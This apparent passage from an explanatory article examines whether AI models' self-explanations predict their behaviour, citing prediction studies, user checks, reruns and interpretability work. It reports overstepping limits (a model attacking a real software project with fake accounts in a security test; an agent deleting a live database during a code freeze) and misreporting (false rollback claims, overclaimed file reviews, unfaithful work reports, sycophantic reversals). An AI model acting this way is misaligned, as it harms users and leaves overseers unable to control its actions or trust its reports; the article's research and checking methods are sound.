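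A model's explanation of one answer can fail to predict its answer to a similar question. In one dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The paired question swapped the positions of the men and women. The principle still favoured continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

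Each model answered each question only once, so GPT-5.2 might have been nearly indifferent between the options and chosen differently by chance. But a model that follows a rule against intervening should continue straight ahead both times, so anyone who relied on GPT-5.2's explanation would still have made the wrong prediction.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. Across the ten models with a reported rate, it ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is a little too strong, because the definition also covers any cases in which the predictors would have guessed wrongly without the explanation.

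On the income questions, these failures were about as common when a person's race, sex or age changed as when it stayed the same, but 1.6 times as common when education changed. In the breast cancer cases, they were 1.83 times as common when the patient's radiation therapy changed. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated evidence, rather than systematically covering up a social bias. That is reassuring on average, but a model could still cover up a bias in a single case. On one income question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status, although its prediction changed when those details did.

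### How much of this is self-knowledge?

Explanations might help for reasons that have little to do with the model that wrote them. Without explanations, the predictors wrongly expected a switch in 17 to 39 percent of cases where the model gave the same answer to both questions. With explanations, they made this mistake in 12 to 20 percent of such cases. Any sensible explanation might have had this effect by reminding the predictors why the original answer made sense.

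To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family. Both models had given the same answer to the same question, and the researchers used only the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Score with the model's own explanations | Score with another model's explanations | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
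| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its answers better than another model's explanations did, by margins too large to be due to chance. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet cited low pay, junior position, age and education. The paired question described someone with more education who had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors guessed a model's answer correctly when given its own explanation, and wrongly when given the other model's.

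But the table also shows that the substitute explanations provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit. Most of what a reader learns from an explanation could therefore come from any capable model defending the same answer. The substitutes work because the models tend to reason alike about such cases, so they would help least where a model has a quirk that the others don't share.

The remaining advantage is evidence of privileged access, as Mayne and colleagues argue. They note that it appears even in the Gemma models, which write no reasoning trace that they could consult. The advantage is weaker evidence that an explanation reports how the model made a particular decision. If GPT-5.2 learned in training to associate short service with leaving, that association could shape its prediction and, separately, its explanation. The explanation would then carry information about GPT-5.2's habits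 even if it drew on nothing from the computation that produced the prediction.

The substitute explainers also each explained their own answer without knowing how the other model had answered other questions. An outsider who had studied that model's earlier answers might do better. Freedman and Toni's estimates from earlier choices did well without any explanations, though in a different task. So the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's answers.

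Explanations also helped less when the predictor was already accurate without them. The three weaker predictors improved by 11 or 12 points, and the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, by about 5, though the researchers tested those two on fewer cases. Without explanations, the stronger predictors were right 78 or 79 percent of the time, about as often as the weaker ones were with explanations.

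### Do explanations help people?

All the predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers a similar task. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and an answer from a "robot", which was really GPT-4. They then guessed how the robot would answer a follow-up question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation.

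After people saw the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. With 700 guesses in each phase, that is about 15 more correct guesses, which could well be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, although some of it may come from seeing the question a second time. So the explanations mainly made people more confident in guesses that were hardly more accurate.

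The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. For example, one volunteer read that a government programme offers free lunches to eligible pupils and correctly predicted the robot's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. In Hong and Roth's example, a volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the robot would call police officers' work dangerous.

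Language models doing the same task seemed to benefit far more. A weaker judge improved by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. Part of that gain may be an artefact of the judges first having to decide whether they could infer the answer at all. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time on one set of questions, which is worse than chance, probably because it often didn't guess. Explanations may have raised its score partly by making it guess more often. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, the judge's answers matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time.

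Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models, but their figures support at most a small benefit for people. People's accuracy fell slightly on one of the seven kinds of follow-up question and did not change on another. The study is small, and explanations from models newer than GPT-4 may help people more. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an employer reading an explanation will gain as much from it as a language model does.

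### Why a good prediction doesn't prove a true cause

Mayne and colleagues defend their measure by comparing self-explanations to LIME and SHAP, two established tools that approximate a complex model with a simpler one. Researchers judge the simpler model by how well it predicts the complex one on similar inputs. That is a sensible standard for the employer with another hundred applicants. Self-explanations also improved predictions about 18 models, which rules out the most pessimistic view, that they have no systematic connection with what models do.

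An explanation can earn a high score without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it can correctly describe a model's tendency and still misdescribe the process behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 47 and 38 by carrying the 1, while Anthropic's researchers found two parallel paths in its activations. A reader given either account would expect the model to answer 85. Predictions about the answer can't distinguish the two accounts, because they agree on every sum the model gets right.

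The test can also miss a cause that stays the same in both questions. Suppose the researchers tested the hiring chatbot by varying the applicants' experience and education, but always put A first. The explanation "A has more experience" might predict the choices well even if the chatbot also favored A in every pair for coming first. Since the order never changed, leaving it out of the explanation would not make the predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues turned each dataset into questions using fixed templates, so their scores don't measure the influence of wording or layout.

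The method can also miss explanations that are faithful. In another of the car dilemmas, both options led to five deaths, and GPT-5.2 said that it was choosing one "arbitrarily" because the instructions required a choice. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gives a predictor no useful information. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether such a statement is faithful. To find out, they would have to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers varied.

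Randomness in the answers also limits the highest possible score. The researchers had Qwen 3 32B answer the related questions repeatedly and calculated that a predictor who knew its most likely answer to each one would score 77.8 percent. The model's explanations scored 35.6 percent, so most of the shortfall comes from something other than randomness, such as reasons the explanations left out or got wrong.

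Even a high average is little help in judging a particular explanation. Predictors guessed wrong about 27 times in 100 without GPT-5.2's explanations and about 18 times in 100 after reading them. That net improvement hides cases in which an explanation turned a right guess into a wrong one. The study gives users no way to tell whether an explanation is helpful or misleading, apart from the model's stated confidence, which is a modest clue. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

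### When a model's judgement doesn't predict its conduct

These studies test predictions from one answer to another of the same kind. An incident in July 2026 let researchers ask whether what a model says also predicts what it does in the middle of a long task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and that the model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports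 that no harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

If that belief explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary and, separately, asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

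After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior did not change, and with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Anyone predicting the model's behaviour from its answers would have expected it to stop, and would nearly always have been wrong. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between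 what they said and what they did.

The replay also casts doubt on the reason Mythos 5 had given. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid. All of them supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue its task, which was that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but had too little information about the training to confirm this. If they are right, the model stated this belief at least partly because it was already inclined to continue, so the belief is a poor explanation of why it continued.

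This doesn't contradict the positive results. A judgement that an action is harmful is not an explanation of a choice, and it predicts behaviour only if the model acts on its judgements. The experiment also covers only one type of cybersecurity task, with the models' usual safeguards against hacking switched off. But it shows how much a model's words in one setting can differ from its behaviour in another. The hiring chatbot would very likely agree that the order of two résumés shouldn't influence a hiring decision, but that would be little reason to think the order had no influence.

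Much of the investigators' analysis relied on the models' reasoning traces and answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. Any user faces the same difficulty. Their firmest finding didn't rely on the model's explanations, because they tested it by changing the information the model was given, running it again and observing what it did.

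## What can a user check from the chat window?

Users can check much of what a chatbot tells them, even though most can't replay an incident in a simulator as UK AISI's researchers did. This is possible because one reply usually contains several claims that need different checks. Suppose the hiring chatbot writes, "I read both résumés and weighed each applicant's strengths. I chose A because A has ten years of experience."

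| Claim | What the user can check it against |
|---|---|
| A has ten years of experience | The résumé |
| The chatbot read both résumés | The app's record of the files it opened |
| A's experience made the chatbot choose A | New runs in which A has less experience |
| The chatbot weighed each applicant's strengths | Nothing outside the model |

When a chatbot says it chose between résumés A and B by weighing their strengths, it is describing its inner processing. The user can't confirm this from the text, because a chatbot that simply favoured the first résumé could write exactly the same explanation. Users can test such a claim only if it implies something they can observe. For example, "It was nearly a toss-up" implies that repeated runs will split between A and B.

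### Facts outside the chatbot

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, a model that can run commands and edit files as well as write text. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had ruled out a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, and had told him that every version of the database was gone. He ran the rollback anyway and got his data back.

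He could have found the error in Replit's documentation without trying a rollback. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which stated that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists a recovery method for each type of database.

The agent also admitted running commands without permission, which a log could confirm, and said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. Nothing outside the model could confirm or refute the panic. The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how far his questions shaped the confession. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the programmer Sean Goedecke infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin kept pressing the agent until it admitted its mistakes. A model continues the conversation it is given, so a remorseful confession is likely after an argument about lying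 and broken rules, whatever happened earlier.

A month later, the social network X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for less than half an hour. When users asked Grok why, it gave incompatible replies, three of which Gizmodo collected. One gave "inappropriate posts" as the reason, another cited a statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and a third denied that the suspension had happened. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found a reply in French that cited statistics on race and homicide, and one in Portuguese that suggested bugs or mass complaints.

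X had suspended Grok's account, so Grok could not have found the reason in its own activations, even with perfect access to them. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, a report by the news agency AFP, quotes Musk as calling the suspension "just a dumb error" and adding that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

Grok's denial that it had been suspended was easy to refute, because users had screenshots of the suspended account. Grok called the screenshots fabricated, according to Al-Sibai in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*. The reasons it gave for the suspension were harder to check. Al-Sibai couldn't find the post about Gaza that Grok blamed, and X gave no official explanation. Users could see that the replies conflicted, but not which of them, if any, was right. Somebody can check a claim about the outside world, though that person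 may work for the company that runs the service.

### What the chatbot did

Claims about actions matter most with agents, which may work for hours before reporting back. The software around an agent usually logs every command it runs and every file it opens. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the model doesn't write this log, so it is an independent record for checking the report. In thousands of real coding sessions, they found that the agent's final report referred to about one logged action in eleven. A summary has to leave most things out, but with so few actions mentioned, a command's absence from the report is almost no evidence that the agent didn't run it.

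Models' reports of their own work also contain errors. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and describe the scope of their review. Each set fitted within the model's limits. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In about half of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another quarter it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

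Long reviews may be an especially bad case. In the small coding tasks of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 agents never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, although two did so twice in 12 runs. Ordinary work seems to fall between these cases. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real projects with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports.

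Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged the changes a user had asked for, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place. A user who checked only that the tests had passed would have missed this. It is better to check the result the user wanted, such as the page, the file or the sent email.

Users without a log can often inspect the result directly. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, and the user asked how. The agent listed the files, found 10 and corrected the number. The question helped because it led the agent to check the files. A log that appears only as text in the chatbot's reply can't replace a real log, because the model may have made it up.

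### Running the question again

The claim that experience made the chatbot choose A has no record to compare it with, but the user can test it with the method researchers use, changing the input and watching the answer. Here is how an employer could test whether the order of the résumés matters:

1. Paste the original message into a new chat, including the remark "I'm leaning towards A", and write down which applicant the chatbot picks. Don't ask for reasons, because that request might change the choice.
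2. Prepare a second version that differs in one respect. Here, put B's résumé first and leave everything else alone, including the labels "A" and "B".
3. Decide how many times to run each version, and alternate between them, starting a new chat every time.
4. Count how often the chatbot picks A in each version, and compare the counts.

The labels matter because a model may favour a letter rather than a position. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), one model did very well when the right résumé came first in a list of 15. Much of that advantage came from the label "A", which the first résumé always carried. An employer who swapped the résumés and relabelled them to match the new order would change both the applicants' positions and their labels. It's better to test the labels separately by exchanging them while the résumés stay in place.

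To test whether gender affects the answer, the employer has to change every pronoun and title along with the name, or the résumé will contradict itself. The employer also needs more than one pair of names, because a name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well. Keita and colleagues used hundreds of names for each group for this reason.

The employer can delete "I'm leaning towards A" to see whether that remark influenced the chatbot's choice. To test the chatbot's explanation that it chose A for experience, the employer can cut A's experience to match B's. If the chatbot still picks A just as often, its choices probably didn't depend on experience, unless another of A's strengths was enough by itself.

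For comparison, the employer could also try a trivial rewording, such as changing "which would you hire?" to "who would you hire?". Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even trivial edits can change an answer. If the rewording changes the counts as much as the order does, the result is better evidence that the choice is unstable than that order affects it.

### How many runs are enough?

The chatbot might pick A in 8 of 10 runs when A comes first and in 3 of 10 when A comes second. Chance could produce a gap that large.

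Fisher's exact test, which many free online calculators offer, measures how surprising such a gap would be if order made no difference. The chatbot picked A in 11 of the 20 runs. If order were irrelevant, those 11 picks could have fallen on any 11 of the runs with equal probability, and there are 167,960 ways to choose 11 runs from 20. In 11,720 of them, the split between the two versions is at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in one direction or the other. Dividing gives the two-sided *p*-value:

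*p* = 11,720 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.07

If order had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time. Researchers conventionally look for a *p*-value below 0.05. That threshold is arbitrary, but a value of 0.07 is suggestive, not conclusive, evidence. The probability that order has no effect is a different number, because it also depends on how likely an effect was to begin with, and other studies have found order effects in hiring tasks.

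If the same rates held over 20 runs of each version, the counts would be 16 and 6 and the *p*-value would drop to about 0.004, which would be strong evidence. But the gap might shrink. Counts of 14 and 7 would give a *p*-value of about 0.06, and the employer's evidence would be roughly as strong as it was after ten runs.

More runs also make the employer less likely to miss a real effect. If the chatbot's true rates were 80 and 30 percent, ten runs of each version would produce a *p*-value below 0.05 only about 43 percent of the time, while 20 runs of each would do so about 85 percent of the time. A *p*-value above 0.05 from ten runs of each is therefore poor evidence that order doesn't matter.

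A user who gets a *p*-value of 0.07 from ten runs and adds more until it falls below 0.05 will get false alarms more often than the *p*-value implies. It is cleaner to treat the first ten as a hint and start again with 20 fresh runs of each version. Testing many possible causes also makes false alarms more likely. With ten tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one can be as high as 40 percent.

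The larger the effect, the fewer runs a user needs to detect it. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that GPT-4 often chose a candidate with a probability close to zero or one. With a model like that, a strong order effect can show up in a few runs. If A wins all five runs when listed first and none of five when listed second, the *p*-value is 0.008.

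Small effects take too many runs for a user to detect by hand. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in A's rate from 50 to 55 percent, the employer would need to run each version about 1,600 times. Effects of this size can still matter to an employer with thousands of applicants. When Keita and colleagues changed the name, pronouns and descriptive wording on 2,484 résumés, all five models gave average salary estimates that were 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. On a single résumé, either version could get the higher estimate, so a user who tested one or two applicants could easily have concluded that there was no bias, or a bias against men.

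### What reruns leave open

A convincing result shows how the chatbot tends to choose between these two résumés, but not what caused the answer the employer first received. If the true rates are 80 and 30 percent, the chance that the résumés' order caused the original "A" could be anywhere from 62.5 to 87.5 percent.

The test also covers only the causes the user thinks of. The employer may change the order, names and wording while the chatbot is responding to the length of A's résumé, or to a university that the employer didn't consider and the explanation didn't mention. Negative results show only that those particular changes made no large difference.

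A user also can't always repeat a question under the same conditions. Some apps store information about a user and supply it to later chats, so the twentieth run may depend on something the app saved during the first. Turning memory off prevents this, but it may also remove the cause of the original answer if a stored memory influenced it. A choice made late in a long conversation is hard to reproduce in a new chat because the earlier messages are missing. Goedecke mentions that some tools let the user edit an earlier message, which preserves everything before it.

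Developers' hidden instructions are a bigger obstacle, because they stay the same in every run and the user can't change them. xAI could change Grok's, and in July 2025, after Grok had posted offensive replies, it ran what amounts to the same test. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had used "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible lines. An ablation removes one part to see what changes. One of the lines xAI identified was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

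Users can sometimes read a chatbot's instructions. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, describes an instruction that kept Grok from using sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted it because xAI let them see Grok's instructions, but most chatbot users can't count on having that access.

Developers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name the user sees. If the employer ran all the A-first chats on Monday and all the B-first chats on Friday, an update in between could look like an order effect. Alternating A-first and B-first chats avoids this problem, but the results still describe the current model, which may not be the one that gave last month's answer.

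Finally, some actions are hard to repeat because they change the conditions in which they were taken. To test whether a particular instruction led the agent to delete the database, Lemkin would have had to build a copy of the whole project and run the agent on it, say, 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without. Users therefore often have a good record of what an agent did but no practical way to test why it did it.

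### Why asking again is a weak check

Asking "Are you sure that's why?" is much less work than starting 40 new chats, but the reply depends heavily on how the user asks. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured this for answers to moral questions in 11 recent models. They replayed conversations in which a model had already given a verdict and asked for it again, with and without first adding a line from the user.

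When the user stated the opposite opinion with some confidence, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without that statement. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another, the increase was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more to the question (22 points) than to the opinion (13 points), and Claude Opus 5 showed no increase for either. Huang and Zhang found that a model's reaction to one form of pushback barely predicted its reaction to the other.

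Many older models changed their answers more readily when questioned. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a test of ten of them, which reversed 46 percent of their classifications when asked only "are you sure?"

These experiments tested answers, but there is more reason to worry about explanations. In arithmetic, Huang and Zhang saw one model respond to pushback by reworking the problem and correcting itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. A user can check a new sum, but if the hiring chatbot drops "because A has more experience" and cites the order of the résumés instead, the user can't tell whether the new explanation is more accurate or only reflects the user's suspicion. The new explanation needs a rerun test as much as the old one did.

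A user can check whether the chatbot gives the same explanation every time. For factual questions, consistency is some evidence that an answer is correct. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question in 32 ways. GPT-4 was right 54 percent of the time overall and 91 percent of the time when all 32 answers agreed. A weaker model, Falcon-7B, gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people, but only one of those dates was correct.

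For explanations, consistency is worth less. A chatbot may cite experience in every run simply because people usually do.

A second chatbot has even less to go on, because it sees only the text. Mayne and colleagues showed with substitute explanations that its reasons are likely to be similar to the first chatbot's. If it agrees that A won on experience, this mostly confirms that language models tend to give experience as a reason.

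Two chatbots are less independent than two people, even on questions of fact. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A user who picks the two best chatbots may therefore learn less from their agreement.

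A second model is useful when it has something to check against. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports, using the full records of the work. It found 60 percent of them. When they also told it which kinds of error to look for and had it compare each claim with the records, it found 87 percent, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. An employer could likewise have a second chatbot compare every statement about A and B with the résumés. But the chat contains no record of what made the first chatbot choose A, so the second can only offer another plausible reason for that choice.

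## Can researchers check what users cannot?

A researcher who has the model's weights, unlike a second chatbot, can inspect the computation behind an answer, as Anthropic's researchers did when Claude did addition. The researcher can also change that computation. To check explanations in general, researchers need cases where they already know the real reason for a choice.

### Preferences with a known answer

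Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such cases by giving models the reasons themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always had to choose between two apartments that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and scored every option:

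score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, put on a common scale, and *w* is the character's weight for that attribute. The character picks the option with the higher score. The models were given 50 choices per character but never the weights.

Because the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense doesn't help in guessing them. The researchers inferred the weights from new choices the models made. These correlated with the true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate chats, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for Macbeth. The stated weights correlated with the inferred ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for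 the same models without the extra training.

So the models could partly describe preferences they had learned only from examples, with no earlier choices in the chat to reread. Their reports improved after the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the characters, and reports on the other half then correlated at 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for preferences that nobody had instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Common sense could help with these preferences, since ideas about what most people want may shape both the choices and the reports.

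Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might, as a side effect, have taught the models separately to state matching weights. Their reports would then be accurate but not based on the process that produced the choices. Nobody can rule that out from the models' writing alone.

### Good choices, poor reports

Atkinson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on models with downloadable weights, mainly Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. They kept its original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts what each layer does. They saved copies, called checkpoints, during training.

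At checkpoint 1,000, the model's choices matched the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices. A user of the earlier version would have seen consistent choices and reasons stated in exact numbers, but those reasons were a poor guide to how the model behaved.

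To see what had changed, the researchers removed the adapter from more and more layers. The later checkpoint lost its preferences five or six layers sooner, which suggests that it stored them in earlier layers. This fits the constraint nostalgebraist describes, that when a preference forms late, the model has few layers left to put it into words.

A test on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. The model reported its preferences badly when the researchers trained an adapter on all 40 layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers produced reports that were unrelated to the model's choices or tended to contradict them.

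The researchers also let Qwen3-32B reason before it answered. Its reports then stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early drop. This was a single run, but the result fits the idea that writing lets a model feed a result from a late layer back into the first. The model might also have tried out a few choices in its reasoning and inferred its preferences from them.

### Comparing the parts that choose with the parts that report

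Atkinson and colleagues asked whether someone could tell a model that reports its preferences accurately from one that doesn't, without knowing the true preferences. They reasoned that if a report is grounded, the parts of the model that produce the choice should also help produce the report.

The researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned one new character's preferences from the same data, through a second small adapter. This adapter was added to the early checkpoint in one model and to the late checkpoint in the other. All 64 models chose well. The researchers kept only pairs in which the correlation between reports and choices was below 0.3 for the early-checkpoint model and above 0.9 for the late-checkpoint model.

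They then used a technique called attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the small adapter mattered. It works like this:

1. Turn the adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps.
2. At each step, calculate how sensitive the model's output is to each part of the adapter, and multiply that by the part's current contribution.
3. Average the results over the seven steps to get a score for each part.

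The researchers did this once for the probabilities of answering "A" or "B" when the model chose, and once for the digits it wrote when it reported its weights. That gave two long lists of scores, *a* for choosing and *b* for reporting, which they compared by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …))

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions to choosing and reporting, and 0 if no part matters to both. For example, with only three parts, scores of (3, 1, 0) for choosing and (6, 2, 0) for reporting would give 1, while (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5) would give 0.

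The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both groups. It also mattered most for choosing in the accurate reporters, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing in the inaccurate ones, so their reports may have relied on a layer that didn't store their preferences.

This tests grounding because it never compares the reported numbers with anything. The researchers could calculate the score even if the model wrote its report in a language that nobody understands. If the report were accurate only by luck, it would probably have come from different parts of the model than the answer did, and the similarity would be low.

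Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested them experimentally. They ranked the parts by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect returned on the other task. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The method can't yet determine whether a particular report is grounded. Scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and some overlapped with the inaccurate reporters' scores. Atkinson and colleagues say a low score is not strong evidence against a report. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are right for reasons unconnected with its choices.

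Every accurate reporter in this comparison was also built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so the gap might reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. The researchers avoided this problem in a test that used only the early checkpoint and compared the 100 characters it had learned. The model reported more accurately on characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197 and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

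The models made their choices and reported their preferences in separate chats, so even a perfect score would tell us only about a general preference, not a particular decision. In the hiring case, it could show that the chatbot says "I favour experience" because of whatever makes it favour experience, but not that experience decided the choice between these two applicants.

### Training on the results of experiments

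If researchers can find out why a model answered as it did, they can use their findings to train it to explain itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using the kind of hint that models often fail to mention. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to exam questions, ran Qwen3-8B with and without it, and compared the answers. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether the hint would change the answer. This is like asking the hiring chatbot, "Would you have picked A if I hadn't said I was leaning towards A?" and checking its reply by asking the original question again without that remark.

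In another task, while Qwen processed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome and recorded the text it produced next. The table shows how often three models predicted the outcome exactly.

| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after the same training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
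| Qwen, before training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions on which this happened about half the time. Training largely corrected this underestimate, and it helped Qwen much more than it helped Llama, a different model trained on the same examples to predict Qwen's behavior. This is evidence that Qwen has privileged access to the effect of a hint on its answers. Binder and colleagues had found no such evidence, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of influence, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

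This method is only loosely "self-explanation", because the copy that explains the original model has been changed by training. That difference may matter less than it seems. The older Llama 3 8B was about as good as Llama 3.1 8B at describing what various patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent, while a larger Llama with 70 billion parameters did worse on most measures. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

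Even after training, Qwen's predictions were wrong on about one hint question in six, and a wrong prediction reads just like a right one. Li and colleagues say that people must always check explanations from trained models with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. The training also requires questions that an experiment can answer, and nobody knows how well it carries over to other questions.

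*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence against another worry, that a model might simply memorise the explanations it was taught. The training answers stayed fixed while the model's behaviour drifted away from them. The model's explanations described its new behaviour better than those answers did, whereas a model that had memorised the answers would have kept giving them.

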